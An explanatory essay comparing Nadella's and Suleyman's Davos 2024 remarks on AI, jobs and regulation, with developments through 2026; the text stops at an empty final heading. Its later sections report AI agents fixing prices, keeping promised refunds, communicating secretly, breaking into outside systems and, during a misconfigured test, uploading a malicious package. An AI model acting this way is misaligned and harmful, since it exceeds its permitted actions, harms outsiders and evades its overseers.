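# Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman at Davos 2024 on AI, jobs and governance

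## The speeches and interviews of January 2024

Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman spoke separately in January 2024 at the World Economic Forum's yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Both discussed what artificial intelligence would do to economies and how governments should respond. Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, that AI could revive economic growth and that the world needed common norms for it. Suleyman was then the chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, and went to work for Nadella two months later. He told the American business channel CNBC that AI tools, left to the market, would replace workers in the long run, and on two panels he named AI capabilities that he thought would need regulation.

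The meeting ran from 15 to 19 January under the theme "Rebuilding Trust", with AI as one of its four sub-themes, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT just over a year earlier, in November 2022. Suleyman joked to CNBC that the event had turned into "the World AI Forum", as Fortune (2024) reported. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had just published an estimate that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, and Gita Gopinath, its second-in-command, explained the number at a session on banking. *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) quotes her as saying that about half of the affected workers would become more productive, while the other half, or about a fifth of the world's workforce, "will have a hard time", with lower wages or lost jobs.

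Her two halves correspond roughly to two kinds of technology. Labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive in the jobs they keep. Labor-replacing technology does work that people were paid for, so an employer needs fewer of them for the same output. The same tool can be both, depending on who buys it and why.

### The two speakers

Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992 and had run it for ten years by the time of the meeting. Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI. Letzing (2024) recounts in *Microsoft’s CEO on AI and limiting ‘unintended consequences’* that Microsoft put in an initial $1 billion in 2019, when OpenAI was a little-known laboratory, and that it briefly overtook Apple as the most valuable company in the world in the week before Davos. Microsoft sold AI assistants, which it calls copilots, for programming, office work, computer security and medicine. It built such products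 on OpenAI's foundation models, which are large general models on which developers can build many different applications. Nadella thus had a commercial interest in the adoption of AI, and he told Schwab that 2024 would probably be the year when "all of this will scale".

Suleyman left Oxford without a degree and worked as a negotiator for the United Nations and the Dutch government, according to *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024). In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company for £400 million in 2014, and Suleyman stepped down five years later. In September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book on how AI and bioengineering could reshape society.

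By January 2024 Suleyman was running Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Pi, like ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text to produce language. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, explained on a World Economic Forum podcast from Davos that developers collect billions of web pages and teach the model to predict the next word in a sentence. Training on that one task also enables the model to translate, program and do some reasoning.

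Inflection competed with Microsoft's assistants. But Microsoft and its co-founder Bill Gates had also both joined Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round in 2023, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders*.

### The four appearances

| Date | Speaker | Occasion and host | Others on stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Nadella | Conversation with Klaus Schwab | None | AI in science, the economy and government |
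| 17 January | Suleyman | Interview on CNBC's *Squawk Box* | CNBC's presenters | Expectations of AI; jobs |
| 17 January | Suleyman | Town hall "How to Trust Technology", Ben Thompson | Ayanna Howard | Whether people should trust AI |
| 18 January | Suleyman | Panel "Hard Power of AI", Andrew Ross Sorkin | Nick Clegg, Leo Varadkar, Karoline Edtstadler, Dmytro Kuleba | AI in war, elections and international politics |

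Nadella and Suleyman did not appear together in any of these speeches or interviews, and neither responded to the other. Anyone who describes a debate between them is combining their answers to different questions.

Schwab's questions were friendly. He opened the half hour by thanking Nadella for Microsoft's help with the Global Collaboration Village, a virtual meeting place that the Forum had built with Microsoft and Accenture, and he compared AI to the invention of printing. Nadella called AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across the whole economy, like electricity or the computer. When asked what the discussion had overlooked, he named science and gave the example of a new battery material that needs 70% less lithium, which Microsoft had found with its own AI models and a US national laboratory. He also outlined a two-part approach to regulation. Developers would put foundation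 models through red teaming, deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm. Governments would then apply risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Schwab asked about productivity, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries, but not about whether people would lose their jobs to AI.

On 17 January, Suleyman was one of twelve guests, most of them heads of large companies, on CNBC's *Squawk Box*, which was broadcasting live from Davos. The presenter asked whether AI would "replace humans in the workplace in massive amounts", according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder*. Suleyman's reply about labor-replacing tools became his best-known remark of the week. Much of the contrast between Suleyman and Nadella on employment comes from who was interviewing them.

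Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, moderated the town hall, and most of the questions came from the audience. Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, began by describing her experiments on evacuations. Her team filled a building with smoke, set off the alarm and had a robot lead people away from exits whose signs they could see. People repeatedly followed the robot, even after seeing it make mistakes. Howard concluded that people trust technology too much, and then overreact when it fails.

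Suleyman agreed that users of language models should be skeptical, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. He said that every screen in Pi carries a reminder not to trust what the AI says, and that after half an hour Pi suggests a return to the real world. But he expected developers to "largely eliminate hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, within about three years. He also expected the next two generations of models to work as agents, meaning that they would carry out a series of steps toward a goal on a user's behalf, not only answer questions. He named properties that he thought made AI riskier, including autonomy (the degree to which a system acts without human oversight) and generality (the range of tasks that one system can do).

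The next evening's panel was the most political of the four. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, was president of global affairs at Meta. Varadkar was prime minister of Ireland, Edtstadler was Austria's minister for the European Union and the constitution, and Kuleba was foreign minister of Ukraine. Sorkin is a *New York Times* columnist and presents *Squawk Box*. Varadkar talked about fake videos in which he appears to sell cryptocurrency. Kuleba said Ukrainian forces normally fire several shots and correct their aim, but a drone linked to an AI system lets them hit a target with one.

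Among these speakers, Suleyman focused on power. He argued that AI makes the ability to act cheap and will spread it to everyone, whether their intentions are good or bad, and he called this "massively destabilizing". An audience member asked him about a test he proposes in *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman thought AI had nearly beaten the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1950 to check whether a machine's conversation can pass for a human's. He wanted to test instead whether an AI could invent a product, have it made and sell it at a profit. In the book, the task is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon within a few months. He expected AI to do this kind of work cheaply before the end of the decade.

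### How good the record is

The surviving record is reliable on what each man argued, but less reliable on his exact words. The Forum published transcripts of Nadella's conversation and of both panels, each with a warning that speech-recognition software produced the text and may have made errors. The transcripts contain many errors. Nadella's dates ChatGPT's appearance to November 2002, twenty years early, and an editor marked the date "[sic]" without correcting it. A few answers later, it quotes him as saying that the world will no longer "put up any wall with" technology companies that neglect safety. Letzing, who works for the Forum, has the sensible reading, "put up anymore with". Whiting, also writing for the Forum, gives a third version with the end of the sentence reworded.

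The World Economic Forum's transcript also contains errors in numbers. At the town hall, Thompson read out the results of a poll on whether the audience's trust in technology had changed over the past year. The transcript gives 30% for "decreased", 70% for "increased" and 18 for "hard to say". These add up to 118 even without "stayed the same", the most popular answer, so the poll is not reliable enough to cite.

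The World Economic Forum's transcript of "Hard Power of AI" contains an error that reverses Suleyman's meaning. He first calls generality more dangerous than narrowness, but in the next sentence he is quoted as calling a "narrow and specific application" "more dangerous" too. He surely meant "less dangerous", because at the town hall the day before he had listed narrowness among the things that lower risk. The mistake may have been his or the transcription software's.

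The Forum also used parts of the same panel in its podcast, which has a separate transcript. Most of the differences between the two transcripts are trivial, such as whether AI reduces the cost of distributing "that to all" or "that tool". But Suleyman's forecast about the entrepreneurial AI begins with "I'm pretty sure" in the podcast transcript, and those words are missing from the transcript of the full panel, so judging how confident he was requires the recording. The full panel's transcript is also undated. Digital Watch's *Hard power of AI* (2024) puts the session at 17:30 on 18 January, and Arab News' *Debates rage at World Economic Forum over need to regulate AI* places it on the Thursday, which is the same day.

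The CNBC interview is the weakest source, but the most quoted sentence comes from it. CNBC's release (2024) about that morning's program confirms that the interview took place and links to the video, but it includes excerpts from nine of the twelve guests and none from Suleyman. The link shows that CNBC named the video after another of his remarks, that AI had reached "peak hype", which he had qualified with "maybe".

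The written evidence for Suleyman's remark about jobs consists of press reports, which cut it in different places. Daniel quotes him speaking of "the long term", followed by an ellipsis. Gizmodo includes the omitted words, "over many decades", but drops a later phrase that Daniel kept. The two versions are consistent, and Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Mustafa Suleyman warns that AI is a 'fundamentally labor-replacing' tool* (2024) agrees on the central words, so there is little reason to doubt that he said them. Without "over many decades", however, a reader could mistake a warning about the distant future for a forecast about the next few years. Gizmodo included that phrase but still presented the remark as an admission that AI "is designed to steal jobs", although nothing in the quoted answer concerns what AI is designed for.

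### Suleyman's move to Microsoft

On 19 March 2024, nine weeks after Davos, Nadella told his staff that Suleyman was joining Microsoft as an executive vice president and chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and would report to Nadella (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, 2024). Suleyman took charge of the consumer version of Copilot, the search engine Bing and the web browser Edge. Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, came with him, as did most of Inflection's staff, according to Bass's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race* (2024). Nadella added that OpenAI remained Microsoft's most important partner.

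Suleyman's duties have changed since then. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, a later message to staff, Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on building Microsoft's own advanced models, which the company calls its superintelligence effort. Suleyman still reported to Nadella. On 1 December 2026, The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* still described him as chief executive of Microsoft AI.

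In January 2024 Suleyman led a separate company, though Microsoft had invested in it, so where he and Nadella agreed, two people had reached the same view from different positions. Since March 2024 he has worked under Nadella and has had Microsoft's products and share price to consider. Agreement between them is now to be expected, and a public disagreement would be more informative.

The speaker list on the World Economic Forum's page for the town hall now gives Suleyman's title as "Chief Executive Officer, Microsoft AI", a post that did not exist on the day he spoke. In the transcript on the same page, Thompson introduces him as the head of Inflection.

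## Whether AI replaces workers or raises growth

### Suleyman's argument

Daniel and Business Insider together quote enough of the CNBC interview to reconstruct how Suleyman reached his remark about labor:

1. Everything of value has come from human intelligence, which Suleyman described as the ability to reason over information and make predictions.
2. AI tools do the same thing.
3. Businesses buy these tools partly because they make existing work "massively more efficient", which saves money.
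4. So if the tools are "left completely to the market", they are "fundamentally labor-replacing".

The claim about intelligence is too broad, because much paid work also requires hands or physical presence, or depends on customers wanting to deal with a person. The claim that AI does what intelligence does was an overstatement in January 2024, and Suleyman weakened it himself the next evening. On the panel about hard power, he called intelligence "a pretty unclear, hazy concept", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, and preferred to talk about what a system can measurably do. A more modest version of the argument avoids both objections by claiming only that a cost-cutting employer needs fewer people as AI becomes able to do more kinds of paid work more cheaply than people can.

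Suleyman told CNBC that AI also lets businesses do things that software could never do before. These new activities can create jobs, but he did not establish whether they would create more jobs than would be lost to the savings.

He also qualified the remark in three ways. It holds only if governments and companies leave matters to the market, which makes it a warning rather than a prediction. He expected AI to augment workers and raise their productivity for about the next twenty years. He called what happens after that "an open question", which is much weaker than his earlier word "fundamentally". The two decades of augmentation are also hard to reconcile with his forecast that within five years AI would be able to run a small business.

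### Tasks, jobs and labor as a whole

A job consists of many tasks, and AI can take over some of them without being able to do the whole job. Whether anyone then loses their job depends on how much customers buy.

Suppose ten translators at an agency each translate ten documents a week, and AI takes over the tasks that used up half of their time. Each translator can now finish 20. If customers still order 100 documents a week, the agency needs only five translators, and the other five lose their jobs even though AI can't do anyone's whole job. If translation becomes cheaper and orders double, all ten stay. If orders triple, the agency has to hire five more.

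If AI takes over a share *a* of the work, demand has to grow to 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level to keep everyone employed. That is twice the old level when AI does half the work, five times when it does 80%, and ten times when it does 90%. When AI does all of it, no amount of demand is enough. This calculation assumes that the remaining tasks take as long as before and that nobody has to check the AI's work. The same kind of tool can therefore help a workforce for years and then shrink it as the tool improves.

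Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on labor depends on the economy, not on AI itself, because people may buy so much more of a cheaper product that making it takes more workers than before. If that is right, Suleyman was wrong to say "fundamentally". Some past technologies have replaced workers, while others have given them more to do. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the editor of an economics journal, contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom machines replaced outright, with the editor's own job. The internet made it much easier to look up the articles that authors cite, and the editor now checks many more of them.

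Even the five translators who lose their jobs may find other work. Workers as a whole lose out only if the economy stops creating enough new work that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

### Two objections from January 2024

Varadkar thought the economy would keep producing such work. When Sorkin asked whether he worried about jobs five or ten years out, he said he didn't. People have always expected new technology to eliminate jobs, he said, but usually some jobs disappear and others appear. He acknowledged that this could be the first exception. He also wanted retraining to be affordable, and thought AI might allow shorter working weeks, but only with deliberate effort.

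The historical record is good evidence about machines that do one kind of work. Displaced weavers, for example, could move to jobs that looms couldn't do. The record is weaker evidence about a technology that also learns new kinds of work, because AI might take the new jobs too. Varadkar's objection therefore holds for AI as it was in 2024, but it doesn't address the long-run case that worried Suleyman.

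Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize later that year, had nearly the opposite worry. In a *Wired* article of 10 January 2024, which Daniel quotes, Acemoglu predicted that AI would be "so-so automation" that takes jobs without the promised productivity gains. He saw no quick fix for hallucinations. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes so-so automation as technology that performs at best slightly better than people but costs the employer less. Acemoglu's example is call-center automation.

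At the translation agency, the software would then cost nearly as much as the five salaries it saves. The price of a translation would hardly fall, customers would order no more than before, and five people would lose their jobs for almost no gain in output. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI. Like Suleyman, Acemoglu expected employers to cut labor costs, but he feared that the tools would not be good enough, whereas Suleyman feared that they would be very good.

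Business Insider reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who was also at Davos, thought companies using AI to replace workers were on the losing side, and that clever companies use it to complement their workers.

### Nadella's argument for growth

Schwab told Nadella that economists had expected the internet to raise productivity but had been disappointed, and asked whether AI would be different. Nadella answered that "inflation adjusted, there is no economic growth in the world", and that growth in rich countries might even be negative. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said the world therefore needed "a new input" and that AI could be it.

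Nadella cited the personal computer as a precedent for AI. He said that even Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting the benefits of information technology, accepts that productivity statistics improved once PCs were everywhere. He wondered how a multinational company had ever made forecasts before email and spreadsheets. He expected AI assistants to change office work as much as PCs had, and to speed up science. He thought smartphones, by contrast, had mostly changed what people consume. He had already said that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, took the "drudgery" out of software engineering and brought back the joy. He named a target of 2 to 3% annual growth after inflation.

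Nadella's premise was wrong. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update*, published two weeks later, put real growth in 2023 at 3.1% for the world and 1.6% for the advanced economies. Of the seven largest advanced economies, only Germany had shrunk, by 0.3%, while the United States had grown by 2.5%. Taken literally, Nadella's target was one the world was already meeting. The target makes sense for Europe and Japan, where growth was low, and the argument for a new source of productivity there does not depend on his mistake.

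The comparison with the PC also implies a long wait for productivity gains. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow could still joke that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Nadella expected AI to be faster. Cloud computing had taken ten or fifteen years to spread, and he thought AI might take "five or even less", because the cloud and mobile phones that deliver it were already in place. Five years from his remarks would be January 2029.

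This account does not contradict Suleyman's. If orders rise and the agency translates 150 documents instead of 100, it still needs only seven or eight of its ten translators. Productivity is output per hour of work, so it rises whether a company makes more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer. Nadella's point about removing drudgery concerns tasks, and he did not address whether the people who did those tasks would keep their jobs.

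### What they have said since

In February 2026 Suleyman gave a much shorter timetable. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks people do "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He named accounting, law, marketing and project management as examples.

In June Suleyman said on a podcast that he had meant tasks, not jobs, and that AI would help office workers complete their work. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) and *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026) both treat this as a reversal. Mousicos notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made similar reversals in May. Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. Suleyman's February forecast did refer to tasks, but automating most of a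 job's tasks could still reduce employment. If "most tasks" means 80% of an accountant's work, demand for accounting would have to grow fivefold to keep every accountant employed.

On 6 October he cited Acemoglu's estimate that AI will replace only about 5% of human work in the next ten years. According to IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Acemoglu thinks that AI could technically automate about 20% of work, but that companies will adopt it too slowly to get beyond 5%.

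The essay appeared in the first issue of *The Humanist Review*. That issue's contents page, The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026), carries Microsoft's header and terms of use and links to Microsoft AI, so Suleyman was recommending an article from his own company's magazine. This connection does not make the estimate wrong. Acemoglu had reached it two years earlier, in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", and the essay criticizes the industry. The Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), lists the business models of large technology companies and an ideological fixation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, among the causes of excessive automation.

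The 2024 paper estimated that AI could profitably do about 5% of tasks within ten years, raising US output by about 1%, as MIT Sloan reports. The gain is small because automating a task adds only the cost it saves, not the task's whole value, so saving a fifth of the cost on 5% of tasks comes to 1%. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he does not think is near.

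His best argument is that a good model doesn't automatically make a useful product. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already about 95% accurate in 1997, but because of takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems, consumers got little from it for two decades. Programmers likewise spend much of the time AI saves them fixing its code. I trust that argument more than his 5% estimate, which is probably too low because it hasn't changed since 2024, while AI has become far more capable.

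Suleyman can hold both positions only if "automate" in February meant that AI would be able to do the tasks, whether or not employers used it. Otherwise, fully automating most office tasks by August 2027 would replace more than 5% of work by 2036. His latest forecast is about ability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that on 7 December Suleyman expected AI to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to distinguish what AI can do from its effect on employment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

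Nadella has moved from promising growth to attaching conditions to it. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI would lose the public's permission to use so much energy unless it improved things like health and education, and that it would look like a bubble if only technology companies gained. *'The last thing any of us want'* (Moore, 2026) reports that in June he warned that AI could "hollow out entire industries" and compared the moment to the early years of globalization. He was cautioning against giving AI models too much control and information, so he seems to have had in mind not only workers but also companies that lose their business to AI suppliers. The comparison is still telling, because globalization raised total output while some industries and towns lost heavily. In 2024 he had compared AI only to technologies with better reputations.

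### The evidence so far

Employment can fall for many reasons besides AI, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that compare workers with more and less exposure to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole company. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, published the same year by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both findings can be right, because the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, while the American one found the decline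 among people trying to get their first. Neither study covers the far more capable agents of 2026.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change in jobs from AI, five expected losses and three expected gains. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that a month later more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement of the same name. Employers are less divided. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, nearly every chief executive expected AI to reduce headcount within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). This is evidence of their plans, which companies often fail to carry out.

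Productivity is a better test of Nadella's claim than growth is, because his claim was about using AI. Building data centers adds to a country's output whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them.

According to the translation on 虎嗅网, Acemoglu wrote in the *Humanist Review* essay that AI's progress had not yet appeared in the productivity statistics, and that several studies had found no significant gain at companies that adopted it. Mousicos describes the research as mixed, and notes that some studies suggest AI can save a worker as much as a full day. Time saved on a task raises measured productivity only if it leads to more output or fewer paid hours. Nadella expected the acceleration by 2029.

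## What to regulate: models, capabilities or uses

Governments can regulate AI models, the capabilities of AI systems, or how people use them. At Davos, Nadella proposed rules for models and uses. Suleyman also wanted rules for capabilities.

### Nadella's "both ends"

Schwab asked whether regulators should concentrate on the input side of AI or on its applications. Nadella answered that he would do "both ends of it", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. For models, he wanted evaluations, guardrails and pre-launch red teaming. For applications, existing regulators would apply their current rules, such as health rules for AI in a hospital and financial rules for AI in a bank. This part needs little new law because a medical regulator, for example, already knows what a dangerous mistake looks like.

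Nadella wanted different rules for two kinds of danger. He called deepfakes and bioterrorism "here and now" issues, and wanted to address them with rules on applications and on the spread of information. The other danger was an AI that improves itself until people lose control of it, and he wanted safety measures and regulation in place before anyone uses very large amounts of computing power.

Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But achieving the same ability takes less computing power over time. Suleyman told the town hall that developers could already match GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with one 60 times smaller. If the computing power needed for training fell by the same factor, a model that once took 10²⁵ calculations to train would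 take fewer than 2 × 10²³, and a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

Three months before Davos, Microsoft had backed a stricter policy of coordinated global licensing for frontier models, the most capable ones, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Microsoft also had a joint safety board with OpenAI that reviewed such models before release. Nadella did not ask for licensing in his conversation with Schwab.

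### Suleyman's list of risky properties

Suleyman wanted to judge AI systems by what they can do, such as planning, buying or booking. Each action has risks and benefits that a regulator can assess. At the town hall, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he listed the properties he thought raised the risk and said regulators would have to intervene within the next few years.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
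|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person stays involved | The system takes a series of actions without oversight |
| Generality | It does one narrow task | It tries to be good at everything |
| Self-improvement | People control changes to the model | The model changes how it works without a person involved |
| Stakes | Mistakes cost little | Mistakes can injure people, as in healthcare or driving |

He did not explain how to weigh these properties against each other, or what a high score should require, such as a license, an outside test or a person who signs off each step. He also wanted some bans regardless of risk. He said AI should not campaign in elections, even if it would give voters accurate information, because democracy is for humans.

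Suleyman's "modern Turing test", in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, measures both autonomy and generality. An audience member brought up the test during the panel and asked what it would mean for regulation if an AI passed. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Suleyman did not answer the regulatory question, though he thought the ability might even become available as open source.

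Agents have made some progress toward passing Suleyman's test. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, a sixteenfold increase, in a simulated year of running vending machines. Suleyman's test requires only a tenfold increase, but within a few months and with real customers and suppliers. In Andon Labs' simulations the model also fixed prices with competitors and kept money it had promised to refund.

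### A trading agent under both schemes

Suppose a shopkeeper gives a general-purpose AI agent $100,000 to buy and resell garden chairs online, a trade with no specialist regulator. The agent finds suppliers, writes the listings, sets prices and answers complaints, and nobody checks its work daily.

Under Nadella's scheme, the developer tests the underlying model before launch. Suppose it passes. No equivalent of the health or finance regulator oversees how the shopkeeper uses it, but consumer, competition and fraud law still apply. If the agent fixes prices with rival agents, the authorities can punish the shopkeeper afterwards, provided someone notices.

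Under Suleyman's scheme, the agent scores high on autonomy and generality and low on self-improvement and stakes. It is unclear whether the agent would face strict rules, because he never said how to combine the scores. But lawmakers could use his list to make the agent safer before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring the shopkeeper's approval for any purchase above $1,000 or by confining the agent to one marketplace.

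The stakes also depend on how many people use the agent. If 100,000 shopkeepers each give it $100,000, copies of one model will control $10 billion and share the same flaws. Capability rules can deal with this combined risk, but sector rules mostly can't, because an official who examines one shop at a time sees only a small business.

In June, Nadella suggested that companies give AI agents identities, as they do with employees, according to *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"* (Okemwa, 2026). A marketplace could then trace a price-fixing agent to its owner.

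### Bioweapons, and how developers find flaws

Nadella and Suleyman differed most clearly on bioweapons. Nadella left bioterrorism to rules on uses, while Suleyman wanted developers to remove a model's ability to assist it. Suleyman accepted that it is hard to stop someone from doing bad things with a phone or a laptop, and thought AI was mostly similar. But he argued that a model should not make it easier for an untrained person to produce anthrax, and that developers could hold back that ability "at source". When Thompson pointed out at the town hall that bomb-making instructions are already on the internet and in public libraries, Suleyman replied that what matters is whether a model dramatically lowers the barrier.

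Suleyman had the better answer here. Rules on uses work when people fear punishment or when the authorities can step in early, and neither is likely with someone planning a mass killing. In practice the two approaches may differ little, since the guardrails Nadella wanted before launch could also stop a model from helping such a person. Suleyman was too confident, though, that his method would also work for open models. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of its training.

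They also emphasized different stages of a model's life. Nadella stressed the work before launch, and cited the time OpenAI and Microsoft had spent making GPT-4 safe. Suleyman told a cyber insurer in the town hall audience that developers have to release systems into the world "to really identify their flaws and weaknesses", and praised the way the public had found flaws in chatbots during 2023. He also expected that testing models with batteries of automated attacks would reassure people. But learning from release works much better for a chatbot, whose worst mistake is usually a false statement, than for the trading agent, which may have spent the money before anyone finds its flaw.

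### Clegg's and Howard's objections

Clegg, whose company Meta released its models openly, told the panel that it is always better to regulate the risks than the technology. Suleyman replied that autonomy might need regulating, and that Clegg had just said so himself. Clegg had acknowledged that systems with autonomy and agency of their own would be "a different paradigm", but he thought they were a long way off. He based his objection on a description of the models of the time as very sophisticated autocomplete that could not reason or plan, which is no longer accurate.

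Clegg's approach to deepfakes still makes sense. He wanted the whole industry to agree on invisible watermarks for AI-generated images and video, because nobody can regulate what they can't detect. Such a standard works no matter how capable models become, as long as developers apply it.

Howard complained that AI has no certification. Early light bulbs sometimes exploded in people's homes, she said, and it took a while before inventors had to meet rules and get safety marks such as UL and CE. By contrast, she said, anyone can build and sell an AI product, and buyers take a venture capital investment as a sign of quality. She also wanted designers to assume that the AI is bad and plan around it, as security engineers assume that hackers will get in.

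Suleyman agreed that nobody designed AI products that way, but said people already hold AI to a higher standard than humans. His examples were hospitals, which leave diagnostic models unused even when they perform as well as doctors, and self-driving cars, which have to be safer than human drivers. Both fields already have strict regulators, but nobody sets such a standard for the trading agent, so Howard's point still holds for it. The automated tests Suleyman mentioned later would help only if someone other than the seller chose the questions and the pass mark.

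### What lawmakers chose

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for uses, which Edtstadler described on the panel, and another for models. Spam filters and video games carry little risk, while social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behavior, is a risk the EU does not want at all. High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring fall in between and have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight.

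The tier for models requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks and report serious incidents. These requirements are close to what Nadella described. An annex includes the properties Suleyman named. It lets the European Commission consider a smaller model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

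The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, which also announced a code of practice to help developers show that they comply. The Decoder gives August 2025 as the start date for the rules on general-purpose models. Most rules for high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nadella thought regulators mostly had rules for uses already, but in Europe these have been slower to arrive than the rules for models.

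American states have concentrated on the developers of the largest models. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* summarizes two of the laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

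SB 53 also contains some of Suleyman's thinking. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological weapons, and cyberattacks or thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. But the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that cheats people buying garden chairs falls far below those thresholds. Its use isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act either, so the shopkeeper would still answer mainly to ordinary consumer and competition law.

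None of these laws requires a license to train or release a model. Illinois has come closest to Howard's certification. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It does not cover the companies that worried Howard, the many smaller ones that build products on those developers' models.

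### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computer systems. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, mentions that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and reports that groups of agents had secretly communicated on message boards. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government only heard about it in September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

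Some of the break-ins happened during safety work. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

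Nadella's approach of testing before launch assumes that the test is safe. In these four cases, testing itself caused the damage, so rules that applied only from launch would have come too late. Testing needs its own rules, most importantly for keeping models away from real systems.

Suleyman's warning about autonomy has held up well. His case for finding flaws by releasing models looks weaker, because the owners of the systems had not agreed to take part in an experiment. He had also told the town hall that models get easier to control as they get larger, and the models involved were some of the most capable in existence.

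Sorkin asked Varadkar whether the user or the developer is to blame when someone uses AI to influence an election, and Varadkar said it was mainly the person misusing the technology. The incidents also complicate that answer, because in Anthropic's tests no person had meant to attack an outsider.

Faster reporting would have helped in Australia, but the new American laws might not have required it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor.

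### What Microsoft has adopted

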